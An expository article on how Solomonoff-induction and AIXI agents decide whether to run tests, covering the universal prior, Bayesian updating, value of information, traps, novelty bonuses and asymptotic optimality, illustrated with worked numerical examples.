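# How agents based on Solomonoff induction and AIXI choose experiments

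## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the terms used here

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in an unknown world and tries to collect as much reward as it can. It forms its beliefs using Solomonoff induction, a general method of prediction that gives some weight to every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives more weight to shorter programs, and updates the weights as data come in. It then applies decision theory, taking the action with the highest expected reward under those beliefs at each step. No real machine could run the full calculation, so AIXI serves mainly as a theoretical tool for studying what an extremely capable learner would do if computing power were no obstacle.

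An agent that learns by acting must repeatedly choose between the action that looks best so far and a test, meaning an action for which its remaining hypotheses predict different results. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, calls this the trade-off between exploitation and exploration. Many practical algorithms handle it with a separate rule, such as acting at random a small fraction of the time. AIXI instead chooses every action, including any test, through a single calculation of expected reward, so whether and how it explores depends on how that calculation works.

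Ray Solomonoff published his theory of prediction, Solomonoff induction, in 1964. Marcus Hutter's 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined it with decision theory to define the agent AIXI, and his 2005 book developed the theory at length.

### Actions, percepts and environments

Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor or a checking module issues the reward. The history $h_{<t}$ is the sequence of actions and percepts before step $t$.

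A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, from the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the action just taken. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) gives an example in which an agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. With fair coins, a guess of one head is right half the time, and guesses of zero and two are each right a quarter of the time. The percept probabilities in this example don't depend on earlier steps, but in general they can depend on them in any way, so a door that locks at step 3 may still be locked at step 3 million.

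AIXI's hypotheses are the computable environments, those whose probabilities some program can calculate. This is a weak restriction. Leike argues that it covers most if not all problems in AI, and that current physics gives no evidence of an incomputable universe. The formal class is slightly wider, as it also includes programs that may stop producing percepts, whose probabilities can add up to less than one. Each hypothesis also places the agent outside the environment, connected to it only by actions and percepts. This idealisation causes problems for an agent with a physical body. Leike further assumes that there are finitely many possible actions and percepts and that each reward lies between 0 and 1, to ensure that a best policy exists.

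### The universal prior

A learner with infinitely many hypotheses must give each one a starting weight, and the weights cannot all be equal. Occam's razor is the usual guide for choosing them. In his course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter asks how to continue the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Most people say 5, but the formula $i^4 - 10i^3 + 35i^2 - 49i + 24$ also gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, followed by 29. People prefer 5 because the rule behind it is simpler, but it is difficult to quantify how much simpler.

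Solomonoff based the prior probability of a string on the lengths of the programs that produce it. If a universal computer, one that can run any program, is fed the results of fair coin flips, the chance of producing one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves it. The prior probability of a string is the sum of these chances over all programs whose output starts with that string. Legg compares a one-line program that prints the digit 1 forever with a program that prints the digits of π, which would be at least ten times as long. The endless row of ones therefore has a much higher prior probability.

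Applied to environments, the same idea gives the universal prior:

$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $\nu$ is an environment and $K(\nu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every computable environment has a shortest program, so Solomonoff induction gives each one a positive starting weight, however contrived, and only evidence can rule it out.

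The weights depend on the choice of universal computer. Any universal computer can simulate any other with a fixed number of additional bits, which limits how much program lengths can differ between them. With enough data, the difference stops mattering for prediction, but it may still matter for an agent that acts, because the agent's early beliefs determine which data it will ever see.

### Updating, with a small example

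Suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right, and considers only three programs. The 2-bit program describes a world in which both buttons always give a reward of 0. In the world of the 4-bit program, left always gives a reward of 1/2 and right always gives 0. In the world of the 5-bit program, left always gives 1/2 and right always gives 1.

Program length gives these worlds the weights 1/4, 1/16 and 1/32, which normalise to 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11. The agent now presses left and receives 1/2. This refutes the 2-bit program, which predicted that the agent would receive nothing. The other two programs predicted 1/2, so they keep their ratio of two to one, and their weights rise to 2/3 and 1/3.

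| Program | Left pays | Right pays | Raw weight | Normalised | After left pays 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 8/11 | 0 |
| 4 bits | 1/2 | 0 | 1/16 | 2/11 | 2/3 |
| 5 bits | 1/2 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/11 | 1/3 |

This is the simplest case of Bayes' rule. Observations seldom rule out environments that involve chance so completely. Legg gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be fair, double-headed or double-tailed. Four heads in a row rule out the double-tailed coin, leaving the fair coin with probability 1/17 and the double-headed coin with probability 16/17. The probability of a fifth head is then 33/34, the average of the two remaining hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their probabilities.

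Such a weighted average is a mixture. AIXI's mixture, for which the usual symbol is the Greek letter $\xi$ (xi), takes in every environment in the class:

$$\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})$$

The double bar separates the percepts, to which the environment assigns probabilities, from the actions, which enter only as inputs. The posterior, the agent's belief in an environment after the history so far, follows from Bayes' rule:

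$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}$$

The agent's belief in an environment rises when that environment gave the actual percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and falls when it gave them a lower one. Since actions are inputs, the agent learns nothing from its own choice to press left, only from the percepts that follow.

This scheme works very well for pure prediction. Suppose a computable source $\mu$, unknown to the predictor, generates a sequence of bits, and at each position we square the difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next bit. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of these squares over the whole infinite sequence is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the expected total is therefore at most about 35. However, the theorem applies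 to a passive observer, whose predictions have no effect on later data.

### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

An agent that maximises reward also needs a way to compare reward now with reward later. Legg illustrates this with two agents. The first immediately finds a way to earn 0.5 per step and stays with it. The second spends 90 steps searching, earning an average of 0.1 per step, and then earns 1 per step. The first agent is ahead by 50 to 19 after 100 steps, but the second is ahead by 919 to 500 after 1,000 steps. Which agent is better depends on how much weight is given to later rewards.

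A discount function does that. It gives the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k \ge 0$, and the weights have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the sum of all weights from step $t$ onwards. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, given the history, is its expected discounted future reward as a share of that remaining weight:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left( \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t} \right)$$

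Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do values. With geometric discounting, each step counts for a constant fraction of the one before. Legg's searcher benefits from its 90 steps of searching if that fraction exceeds about 0.991, but not if it is, say, 0.98.

The effective horizon is the number of future steps that contain nearly all the reward the agent cares about. Leike defines it as the smallest number of steps $k$ for which $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small fixed tolerance. An agent that plans only this far ahead misjudges a policy's value by at most $\varepsilon$. The effective horizon depends heavily on the shape of the discount function, as the figures for a tolerance of 1% show.

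| Discounting | Weight of step $k$ | Effective horizon at step $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, 0.9 | $0.9^k$ | 44 steps, at every $t$ |
| Geometric, 0.99 | $0.99^k$ | 459 steps, at every $t$ |
| Power | $k^{-2}$ | about $99t$ steps, growing with age |
| Fixed lifetime $m$ | equal up to step $m$, then 0 | 99% of the steps that remain |

An agent with geometric discounting looks equally far ahead all its life. With power discounting, it looks further ahead as it ages. With a fixed lifetime, it has less and less reason to explore as the end approaches. In all three cases, the reward at step $k$ has the same weight $\gamma_k$ whatever the current step, so the agent does not change its plans merely because time has passed.

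### AIXI's action rule

If the agent knew the true environment $\mu$, it could simply follow the policy with the highest value in $\mu$. AIXI does not know $\mu$, and Hutter's central idea was to put the mixture $\xi$ in its place. The result is a Bayes-optimal policy, one with the highest expected reward as judged by the agent's own mixture. Written out, the action at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \lim_{m\to\infty} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left( \gamma_t r_t + \cdots + \gamma_m r_m \right) \xi(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}, a_{t:m})$$

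The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor, $\xi(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}, a_{t:m})$, is the probability that the mixture assigns to one possible sequence of future percepts, given the history and a particular sequence of future actions. The bracket before it holds the discounted reward along that sequence. Each sum over percepts $e$ averages over the possible percepts, and each maximum over actions $a$ picks the best action given the percepts received by then. The sums and maxima alternate up to time step $m$, and the limit takes $m$ to infinity. The $\arg\max$ on the far left selects the current action with the highest expected discounted reward, assuming the later actions are chosen by the maxima. If several actions tie, any of them will do.

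Information has value because of the order of sums and maxima in the rule. In the two-button example, with weights of 2/3 on the 4-bit program and 1/3 on the 5-bit program, suppose that two steps remain and count equally. A fixed plan to press right and then left has an expected reward of 5/6, and a fixed plan to press right twice has 2/3. But the rule puts the second maximum after the first sum, so the second press can depend on the first result. If right gives a reward of 1, which has probability 1/3, the agent presses it again and gets 2 in total. If right gives nothing, the agent presses left and expects 1/2. The expected total is therefore 1, the same as for pressing left twice. It is 1/6 more than the best fixed plan that starts with right, entirely because the agent can react to the first result.

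*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives an equivalent form of the rule. Every policy that agrees with the agent's past actions is run against every program that agrees with the past percepts. For each policy, the future reward under each program is multiplied by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, and the results are added up. AIXI then takes the next action of the policy with the highest total. The procedure does not explicitly refer to novelty or uncertainty. Leike notes that AIXI still explores when exploring is Bayes-optimal, though in large classes of environments it does not explore completely.

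No computer could run either form, because AIXI is incomputable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this the theory's main difficulty.

### Predictions become accurate for the actions taken

Does the mixture approach the truth once the agent is acting, as it does in pure prediction? In one sense it does. Leike proves that for any true environment $\mu$ in the class, and for any policy $\pi$ that the agent follows,

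$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

with probability 1. The value that the mixture predicts for the agent's own policy approaches the value which that policy really has.

The proof relies on the true environment $\mu$ being one of the terms in the mixture. The mixture therefore always assigns the actual percepts at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ assigns them. For an environment with a 20-bit description, $w(\mu)$ is about one in a million, and it stays fixed as percepts accumulate. If the mixture's predictions kept differing from those of $\mu$, the ratio of its probability for the actual percepts to that of $\mu$ would keep shrinking and eventually fall below $w(\mu)$. The predictions must therefore converge. They converge for the entire future under $\pi$, so the values converge too.

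All of this applies only to percepts that follow actions the agent actually takes. In the two-button example, suppose the 5-bit program is true, so pressing right would give a reward of 1, but the agent's policy is to always press left. Left gives a reward of 1/2 each time. Both surviving programs predicted this with certainty, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor, and the weights stay at 2/3 and 1/3 however many times the agent presses left. The theorem still holds, because the mixture correctly predicts a value of 1/2 for always pressing left. But the agent misses half of the available reward at every step and never tests its belief that right probably gives no reward.

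A percept shifts belief between two environments only if they assigned it different probabilities. Environments that assign the same probabilities to every percept along the agent's actual path, and differ only off that path, therefore keep their relative weights forever. Leike points out that the agent may therefore never discover a policy that is far better in the true environment, because it may never follow a policy to which the mixture assigns a lower value. Hutter had already noted in 2003 that the convergence of $\xi$ to $\mu$ carries over from passive prediction almost unchanged, with the actions as "pure spectators", but that this is not enough to show that AIXI comes to behave like an agent that knew $\mu$ from the start.

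A passive predictor does not have this problem, because it eventually sees every bit of the sequence. An acting agent partly selects its own data. If it kept trying every action in every relevant situation, the convergence theorem would cover all of them. The theorem does not settle whether AIXI does this, which depends on its action rule.

### Traps and recoverable worlds

An agent that tries everything can fall into a trap, which is a situation with low reward that no later action can undo. Hutter's standard example is a pair of environments called heaven and hell, which Legg retells with two unmarked doors. One door leads to high reward at every later step, the other leads to zero reward, and the agent cannot go back. In the second environment, the doors are swapped.

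An agent that knows which environment it is in always picks the right door, but one that doesn't know has to guess, and it learns what it needed to know too late to use it. Any policy, not just AIXI's, loses everything in one of the two environments if it commits to one door, and loses half on average in each if it tosses a coin. So no general agent can be guaranteed to do nearly as well in every computable environment as an agent that was told at the start which environment it is in.

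A recoverable world is one in which the agent can undo every mistake. Leike's formal condition compares two ways of spending the time before step $t$: following the best policy for the true environment throughout, or following the worst one imaginable. From step $t$ onwards the agent acts optimally in both cases. The environment is recoverable if the difference in expected value between the two shrinks to zero as $t$ grows:

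$$\sup_{\pi} \left| \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu}\!\left( V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) \right) - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\!\left( V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) \right) \right| \to 0$$

Here $\pi^*_\mu$ is the best policy for $\mu$ and $V^*_\mu$ is the value it attains.

This condition depends on how the agent discounts future reward as well as on the layout of the world. In a maze where some route always leads back to the good room, the walk may take ten steps without reward. With geometric discounting at 0.9, those ten steps reduce the value by about 65% at any age, so the maze never meets the condition even though a way back always exists. If the agent's effective horizon grows over time, the same ten steps take up a shrinking share of it. Leike notes that any world with finitely many states is recoverable under a growing horizon if some policy leads from each state to every other.

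Recovery can still be slow and lose the agent a lot of reward. Legg describes a room with $N$ buttons, only one of which gives a reward, and it does so at every press. The room has no traps, and naming the right button takes only about $\log_2 N$ bits. With 1,024 buttons that is 10 bits, and a passive predictor facing a 10-bit source would have a total squared error of at most 3.5. The agent has to press buttons one at a time, and on average it will try about 500 wrong ones before it finds the right one.

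## How AIXI decides whether a test is worth its cost

An agent in a room with 1,024 buttons and no other source of reward loses nothing by pressing them. In most tests, though, the agent gives up reward it could be earning in some other way. AIXI runs such a test when the plan with the highest expected reward includes it.

### What counts as a test

A test is an action, or a series of actions, whose results the environments still believed possible predict differently. Leike gives a formula for expected information gain that turns this into a number. For a policy $\pi$ that the agent follows up to step $m$, the expected gain is

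$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \mathrm{KL}_m(\nu^{\pi}, \xi^{\pi} \mid h_{<t})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much $\nu$'s predictions of percepts under $\pi$ differ from the mixture's. It is zero when the predictions agree and positive otherwise, so a policy is a test exactly when its expected information gain is above zero. In the two-button example, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the surviving programs, the expected gain is zero for pressing left and 0.92 bits for pressing right, which is all of the agent's remaining uncertainty.

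For AIXI itself, almost every action is a test in this sense, because its hypotheses include environments that fit the whole history and then behave strangely at the next step, and each of these keeps some weight. A rule such as "run every test" would therefore not help it choose between actions, so it has to work out what each test is worth.

### How the plan includes what the agent will learn

The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by the posterior:

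$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

A policy specifies an action for every possible history, so it can include instructions such as "press right, and go back to left if right gives no reward". Its average reward therefore reflects both the test and how the agent responds to the result.

The same thing happens inside AIXI's action rule, with its alternating sums and maxima. Take a branch of the plan in which the agent does $a_t$ and receives $e_t$. In that branch, the probability of the next percept is

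$$\xi(e_{t+1} \mid h_{<t} a_t e_t, a_{t+1}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t} a_t e_t)\, \nu(e_{t+1} \mid h_{<t} a_t e_t, a_{t+1})$$

The weights on the right are the beliefs the agent would hold after receiving $e_t$, so the maximum in each branch picks the best action according to that branch's updated posterior. Leike notes that reaching a history does not change the Bayes-optimal plan for what to do there, as long as the discounting is consistent over time.

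*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes this as planning through one's own learning, and gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21 per step for as long as the caterpillar stays. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of holding food that gives 150 per step, and otherwise holds nothing. Each move between the plants subtracts 5 from the reward. The discount factor is 0.95, and the values are discounted totals that aren't normalized, so they can exceed 1.

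Staying on the weed is worth 21/0.05 = 420. The alternative is to visit the bush, stay if there is food and return if there is none:

$$-5 + 0.95\left[\,0.1 \cdot \frac{150}{0.05} + 0.9\left(-5 \cdot 0.95 + 0.95^2 \cdot \frac{21}{0.05}\right)\right] \approx 600$$

The Bayes-optimal caterpillar therefore visits the bush, even though it will probably find nothing there.

Many common learning algorithms would not make the trip to the bush, because they pick the policy that looks best under their current beliefs, as if they would keep to it whatever happened. Lidayan and colleagues call such an algorithm certainty-equivalent. It compares 420 for staying on the weed with 280 for moving to the bush and remaining there, so it stays. The algorithm would actually go back to the weed after finding the bush empty, but its estimate leaves this out.

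### The value of information

The value of information is the expected reward with the test minus the expected reward without it. If $T$ is the set of policies that run the test, then

$$\mathrm{VOI} = \max_{\pi \in T} V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - \max_{\pi \notin T} V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})$$

AIXI runs the test if this difference is positive and skips it if the difference is negative. The action rule doesn't include this subtraction, but taking the maximum over all policies has the same effect.

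For the caterpillar, the value of information is 600 − 420 = 180. If the caterpillar had to visit the bush, eat once and return regardless of what it found, the trip would be worth about 365, or 55 less than staying on the weed. The option to remain at the bush if there is food adds about 235. The test is worth running because this gain is larger than the loss of 55.

If no result of a test could change what the agent does next, the second amount is zero and only the cost remains. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of watching television, which may teach the agent a lot but has no value if the knowledge can't raise its return. Searching an empty part of a maze does have value, because it leaves a smaller area to search. Their definition of the value of information differs slightly from the one above. It measures how much an agent's past learning has raised its expected return from its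 current state, and leaves out the cost of that learning.

There is also a ceiling on what any test can be worth. Leike proves that the best value in the mixture is never more than the average of the best values in the individual environments:

$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) \le \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

The right-hand side is the reward the agent could expect if it were told the true environment before acting, without having to test anything. For the caterpillar this is 662.5, so no test could be worth more than 242.5. The actual visit is worth less than that because the caterpillar has to give up some reward to get its information. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point more generally, noting that a Bayes-optimal policy usually earns less reward than the optimal policy for the true environment, since it may need extra actions to find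 out what that environment is.

### A safe action and a risky action

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a small example in which an agent first has reason to test and later has reason to stop. It has a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2, and a risky action that gives 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. In the environment $\nu_i$ the risky action starts to pay at step $i$, and in $\nu_\infty$ it never does. The agent starts with these beliefs:

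$$w(\nu_\infty) = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad w(\nu_i) = \frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)} \quad \text{for } i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

So the risky action has a 1/4 chance of giving reward from step 0, a further 1/12 chance of starting at step 1, a further 1/24 chance of starting at step 2, and so on. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are again shares between 0 and 1.

An agent that never tries the risky action has a value of exactly 0.5. Now suppose it tries the risky action once, at step 0. With probability 1/4 the action pays, the agent stays with it, and its value is 1. With probability 3/4 the action gives nothing, and the agent goes back to the safe action for good. It has then lost one step's reward, which leaves it with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

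$$\frac{1}{4} \cdot 1 + \frac{3}{4} \cdot 0.45 = 0.5875$$

The value of information is 0.0875, so an agent that never tests can't be Bayes-optimal here.

Cohen and colleagues do not work out the best policy. The best time for a single test is later than step 0, because waiting makes it more likely that the risky action has begun to yield reward, although it also delays any gain.

| Step of the only test | Chance that it pays | Expected value at the start |
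|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.500 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 0.588 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0.627 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 0.624 |
| 10 | 11/24 | 0.570 |

Next, suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every $\nu_i$ with $i$ up to 100. The environments with a later start had a combined prior weight of 1/204, against 1/2 for $\nu_\infty$. The agent's belief that the risky action will never pay is therefore

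$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/204} = \frac{102}{103}$$

Taking the safe action afterwards leaves this belief unchanged, since all the remaining environments agree that it gives 1/2.

Is a second test worthwhile at some later step? We can give it every advantage by assuming that, if the risky action will ever pay, it is already paying by then. The value of testing is then at most

$$\frac{102}{103} \cdot 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \cdot 1 \approx 0.455$$

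This bound is below the 0.5 that the agent gets from the safe action. It covers any plan that begins with another test, including plans with more tests after that, so the Bayes-optimal agent never tries the risky action again. By the same arithmetic, a failed test at step 9 instead of step 100 would also be enough to end all testing.

### Horizon, prior and the cost of failure

In this example, how likely does success have to be? Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the risky action now pays 1 and will go on doing so. One test is better than none if $p + (1-p)\gamma/2 > 1/2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This simplifies to

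$$p > \frac{1}{H+1}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

According to *Infomax strategies for an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation* (2016), $H$ is proportional to the effective horizon that geometric discounting produces. With a discount factor of 0.9, $H$ is 10 and the agent needs a 1 in 11 chance. With a discount factor of 0.999, it needs only a 1 in 1,001 chance, so an agent that had failed at step 100 would test again later. The caterpillar's choice also depends on its horizon. At a discount factor of 0.8, visiting the bush is worth 100.5 and staying put is worth 105, so it stays.

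An agent with a horizon of one step can't use what it learns within that horizon, so information has no value in its planning. It may still learn from data that arrive without a test. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction with a constant horizon of 1, and shows that some priors can block testing altogether.

The amount of reward lost when a test fails matters as much as the horizon. The next table gives the probability of success a test must have for the agent to run it when the agent loses one step of reward, 20 steps, or all later reward on failure.

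| A failed test costs | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step without reward | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 20 steps without reward | 46.8% | 15.4% | 1.9% |
| All later reward (a trap) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A longer horizon makes a temporary loss less important, but not a permanent one. If a failed test leads to a trap, even the most patient agent needs better than even odds of success before it gives up a sure reward of 1/2 for a chance at a reward of 1. Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that more exploration is "not worth the risk".

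The prior determines $p$. Suppose only two programs remain, one in which the risky action never yields reward and another, $k$ bits longer, in which it yields a reward of 1 from now on. The longer program has $2^{-k}$ times the weight of the shorter one, so $p = 1/(1+2^k)$. If a failed test loses one step, the test is worth running exactly when $2^k < H$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent will run the test if the longer program is at most 3 bits longer. With 0.999, the limit is 9 bits.

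The value of a test also depends on how firmly the agent holds its beliefs. Researchers have studied this most closely in bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. John Gittins showed that, with geometric discounting, the agent can compute one number for each option and take the option with the highest. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes this number, the Gittins index, as combining an option's expected payoff with the value of the information from trying it. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) explains that when the only alternative is a sure payoff, the agent should experiment if the index is higher than that payoff.

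For example, suppose an option gives a reward of 1 at every step with probability 1/4, and nothing otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.25 per step, but with a discount factor of 0.9 its index is about 0.77. The agent should therefore try it once, even if that means giving up a sure reward of 0.7 for that step.

*Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) proves that, for a broad family of bandits, an uncertain option becomes less attractive as the weight of prior evidence about it grows, even when its immediate expected payoff stays the same. This is because new results move a weakly held belief further. An agent that starts with a uniform belief about an option's success rate raises its estimate from 1/2 to 2/3 after one success. If it starts with a Beta(10, 10) belief, the same success raises the estimate only to 11/21, which will seldom change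 what it does. AIXI has no comparable shortcut, because an action in its environments can change the effects of every later action, so it has to evaluate all the possible sequences of future actions and observations.

### Random exploration and bonuses for novelty

The simplest alternative is an ε-greedy agent, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise does what looks best. In the safe-and-risky example with ε at 10%, the agent takes the risky action in about 5% of steps. If that action never yields a reward, the agent loses 5% of its reward forever. But if the action starts to yield a reward at step 150, the ε-greedy agent finds out after about 20 more steps, while the Bayes-optimal agent that failed at step 100 never does.

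Random exploration ignores how much harm a mistake could do. If the risky action were a trap, the same agent would have a 99.4% chance of falling into it within 100 steps. Random exploration can also miss things. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent whose ε shrinks as $1/t$ may miss features of an environment that appear only at exponentially rare steps, and that a slower decline may miss events that are rarer still. Some practical versions of AIXI add random actions anyway, because they can plan only a few steps ahead. In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), the planner recommends an exploratory action only if the benefit comes within those few steps.

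To encourage exploration, the designer can also add a bonus to the agent's reward for percepts that are new or hard to predict. Such bonuses help certainty-equivalent algorithms, which otherwise leave out the value of information. But they also change the agent's goal. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a bonus that never fades can lead the agent away from the best policy for the real task.

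The standard example is the "noisy TV", a screen that shows random images. Lidayan and colleagues built a small version with eight states in a row, a television near the start and the only real reward at the far end. They gave a simple learning agent a bonus proportional to its prediction error, which never went away at the television because random images can't be predicted. When the bonus was large enough, the agent reliably learned to watch television and collected almost no real reward. The researchers then changed the bonus so that at each step it depended only on the change in a running score. Over time these bonuses largely cancel out, so the agent can't keep collecting them by standing still. With this version, the agent found the real reward sooner than with no bonus and did not get stuck.

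*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that some bonuses can lead an agent to skip the only informative action. In one example, an alarm will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent must commit permanently to inspection or play. If it inspects, it learns immediately whether the alarm will ring, but a display stays off from then on. If it plays, the display keeps showing digits and colours that follow a known random rule, but the agent misses its chance to learn about the alarm at the start. The results come from calculating exactly which policies maximise each bonus, so poor learning can't explain them. A bonus for rarely seen observations favours play whenever the scoring period is at least 64 steps. Bonuses for surprising observations and for influence over future observations each favour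 play at every discount factor.

A bonus for information gain does favour inspection in this example. AIXI differs from that too, because it has no use for information that can't increase its reward. Neither mode of the alarm pays anything, so AIXI would be indifferent between them unless knowing about the alarm could help it earn reward later. (Agents that take information itself as their goal behave differently.)

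*From AGI to ASI* says that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploration and exploitation "automatically, or rather, implicitly". Early on, AIXI is very uncertain, and actions that reduce the uncertainty help it earn more later, so they already count as high-reward. The paper adds that AIXI, unlike an agent given bonuses for novelty, explores only when it expects exploring to be useful, and that it stops once it is certain enough. The examples above support most of this account, but AIXI can also stop while it is still very unsure. For example, it won't run a test with a 49% chance of doubling its reward forever if failure means a trap.

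### Optimal by the agent's own beliefs

AIXI's choice of tests is Bayes-optimal with respect to AIXI's prior, as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes. According to *From AGI to ASI*, this means that no agent has a higher expected reward when environments are weighted by the universal prior, although other agents may do better in particular environments.

The safe-and-risky example shows how large the difference can be. The environment $\nu_0$ is the only one where an agent that tests once, at step 0, does better than an agent that never tests. There it gets 1 instead of 0.5, while in the infinitely many other environments it gets 0.45 instead of 0.5. Testing still does better on average because the agent gives $\nu_0$ a weight of 1/4. By the same calculation, the agent would not test at step 0 if that weight were below 1/11.

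Pareto optimality does not justify AIXI's choice independently of its prior. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including a policy that never tests anything. For any policy and any rival that acts differently at some point, there is a computable environment that gives full reward forever for the policy's action at that point and nothing for the others.

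Another defence is that AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, which measures intelligence as average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones. This restates Bayes-optimality, because the score uses the same kind of weights as AIXI's prior. Leike shows that a different choice of universal computer can make AIXI's score very low, and concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes that AIXI may never come to act optimally if its universal prior is badly chosen.

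In the safe-and-risky example, two agents with different priors may disagree about whether the first test is worthwhile, and each is right given its own beliefs. Only trying the risky action can settle the disagreement, and the more pessimistic agent may never try it.

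## Why AIXI can stop testing and stay wrong

AIXI chooses the best tests according to its own prior. A more demanding standard, which doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, is that the agent eventually earns as much reward in the true environment as any agent could from the same position.

### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this standard. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every environment $\mu$ in the class, the gap between the best possible value and the policy's own value shrinks to zero:

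$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero on average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

In both cases, the histories are those that $\pi$ itself produces in $\mu$. If chance plays a part, the limit must hold with probability 1. Leike also uses a version "in mean", which requires only that the expected gap shrink to zero.

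A two-armed bandit, a machine with two levers and fixed payoffs, shows the difference between strong and weak asymptotic optimality. Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 1/2, the right always gives 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that presses left at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and right at all other steps, is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because at each of those steps its value is at least 0.05 below the best possible. It is weakly asymptotically optimal, because its mistakes become so rare that the average gap is only about 0.004 over the first 1,024 steps and keeps falling. An agent that always presses left has a gap of 1/2 at every step, so it is neither strongly nor weakly asymptotically optimal.

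The comparison behind the guarantee always starts from the agent's current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap therefore counts as optimal, since no other policy would do better from there.

### Orseau's theorem

In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, and that no other Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior over this class is either. This disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is optimal in this sense. Lattimore and Hutter remark that the result was somewhat surprising, because people usually assume that Bayesian agents explore in a principled way.

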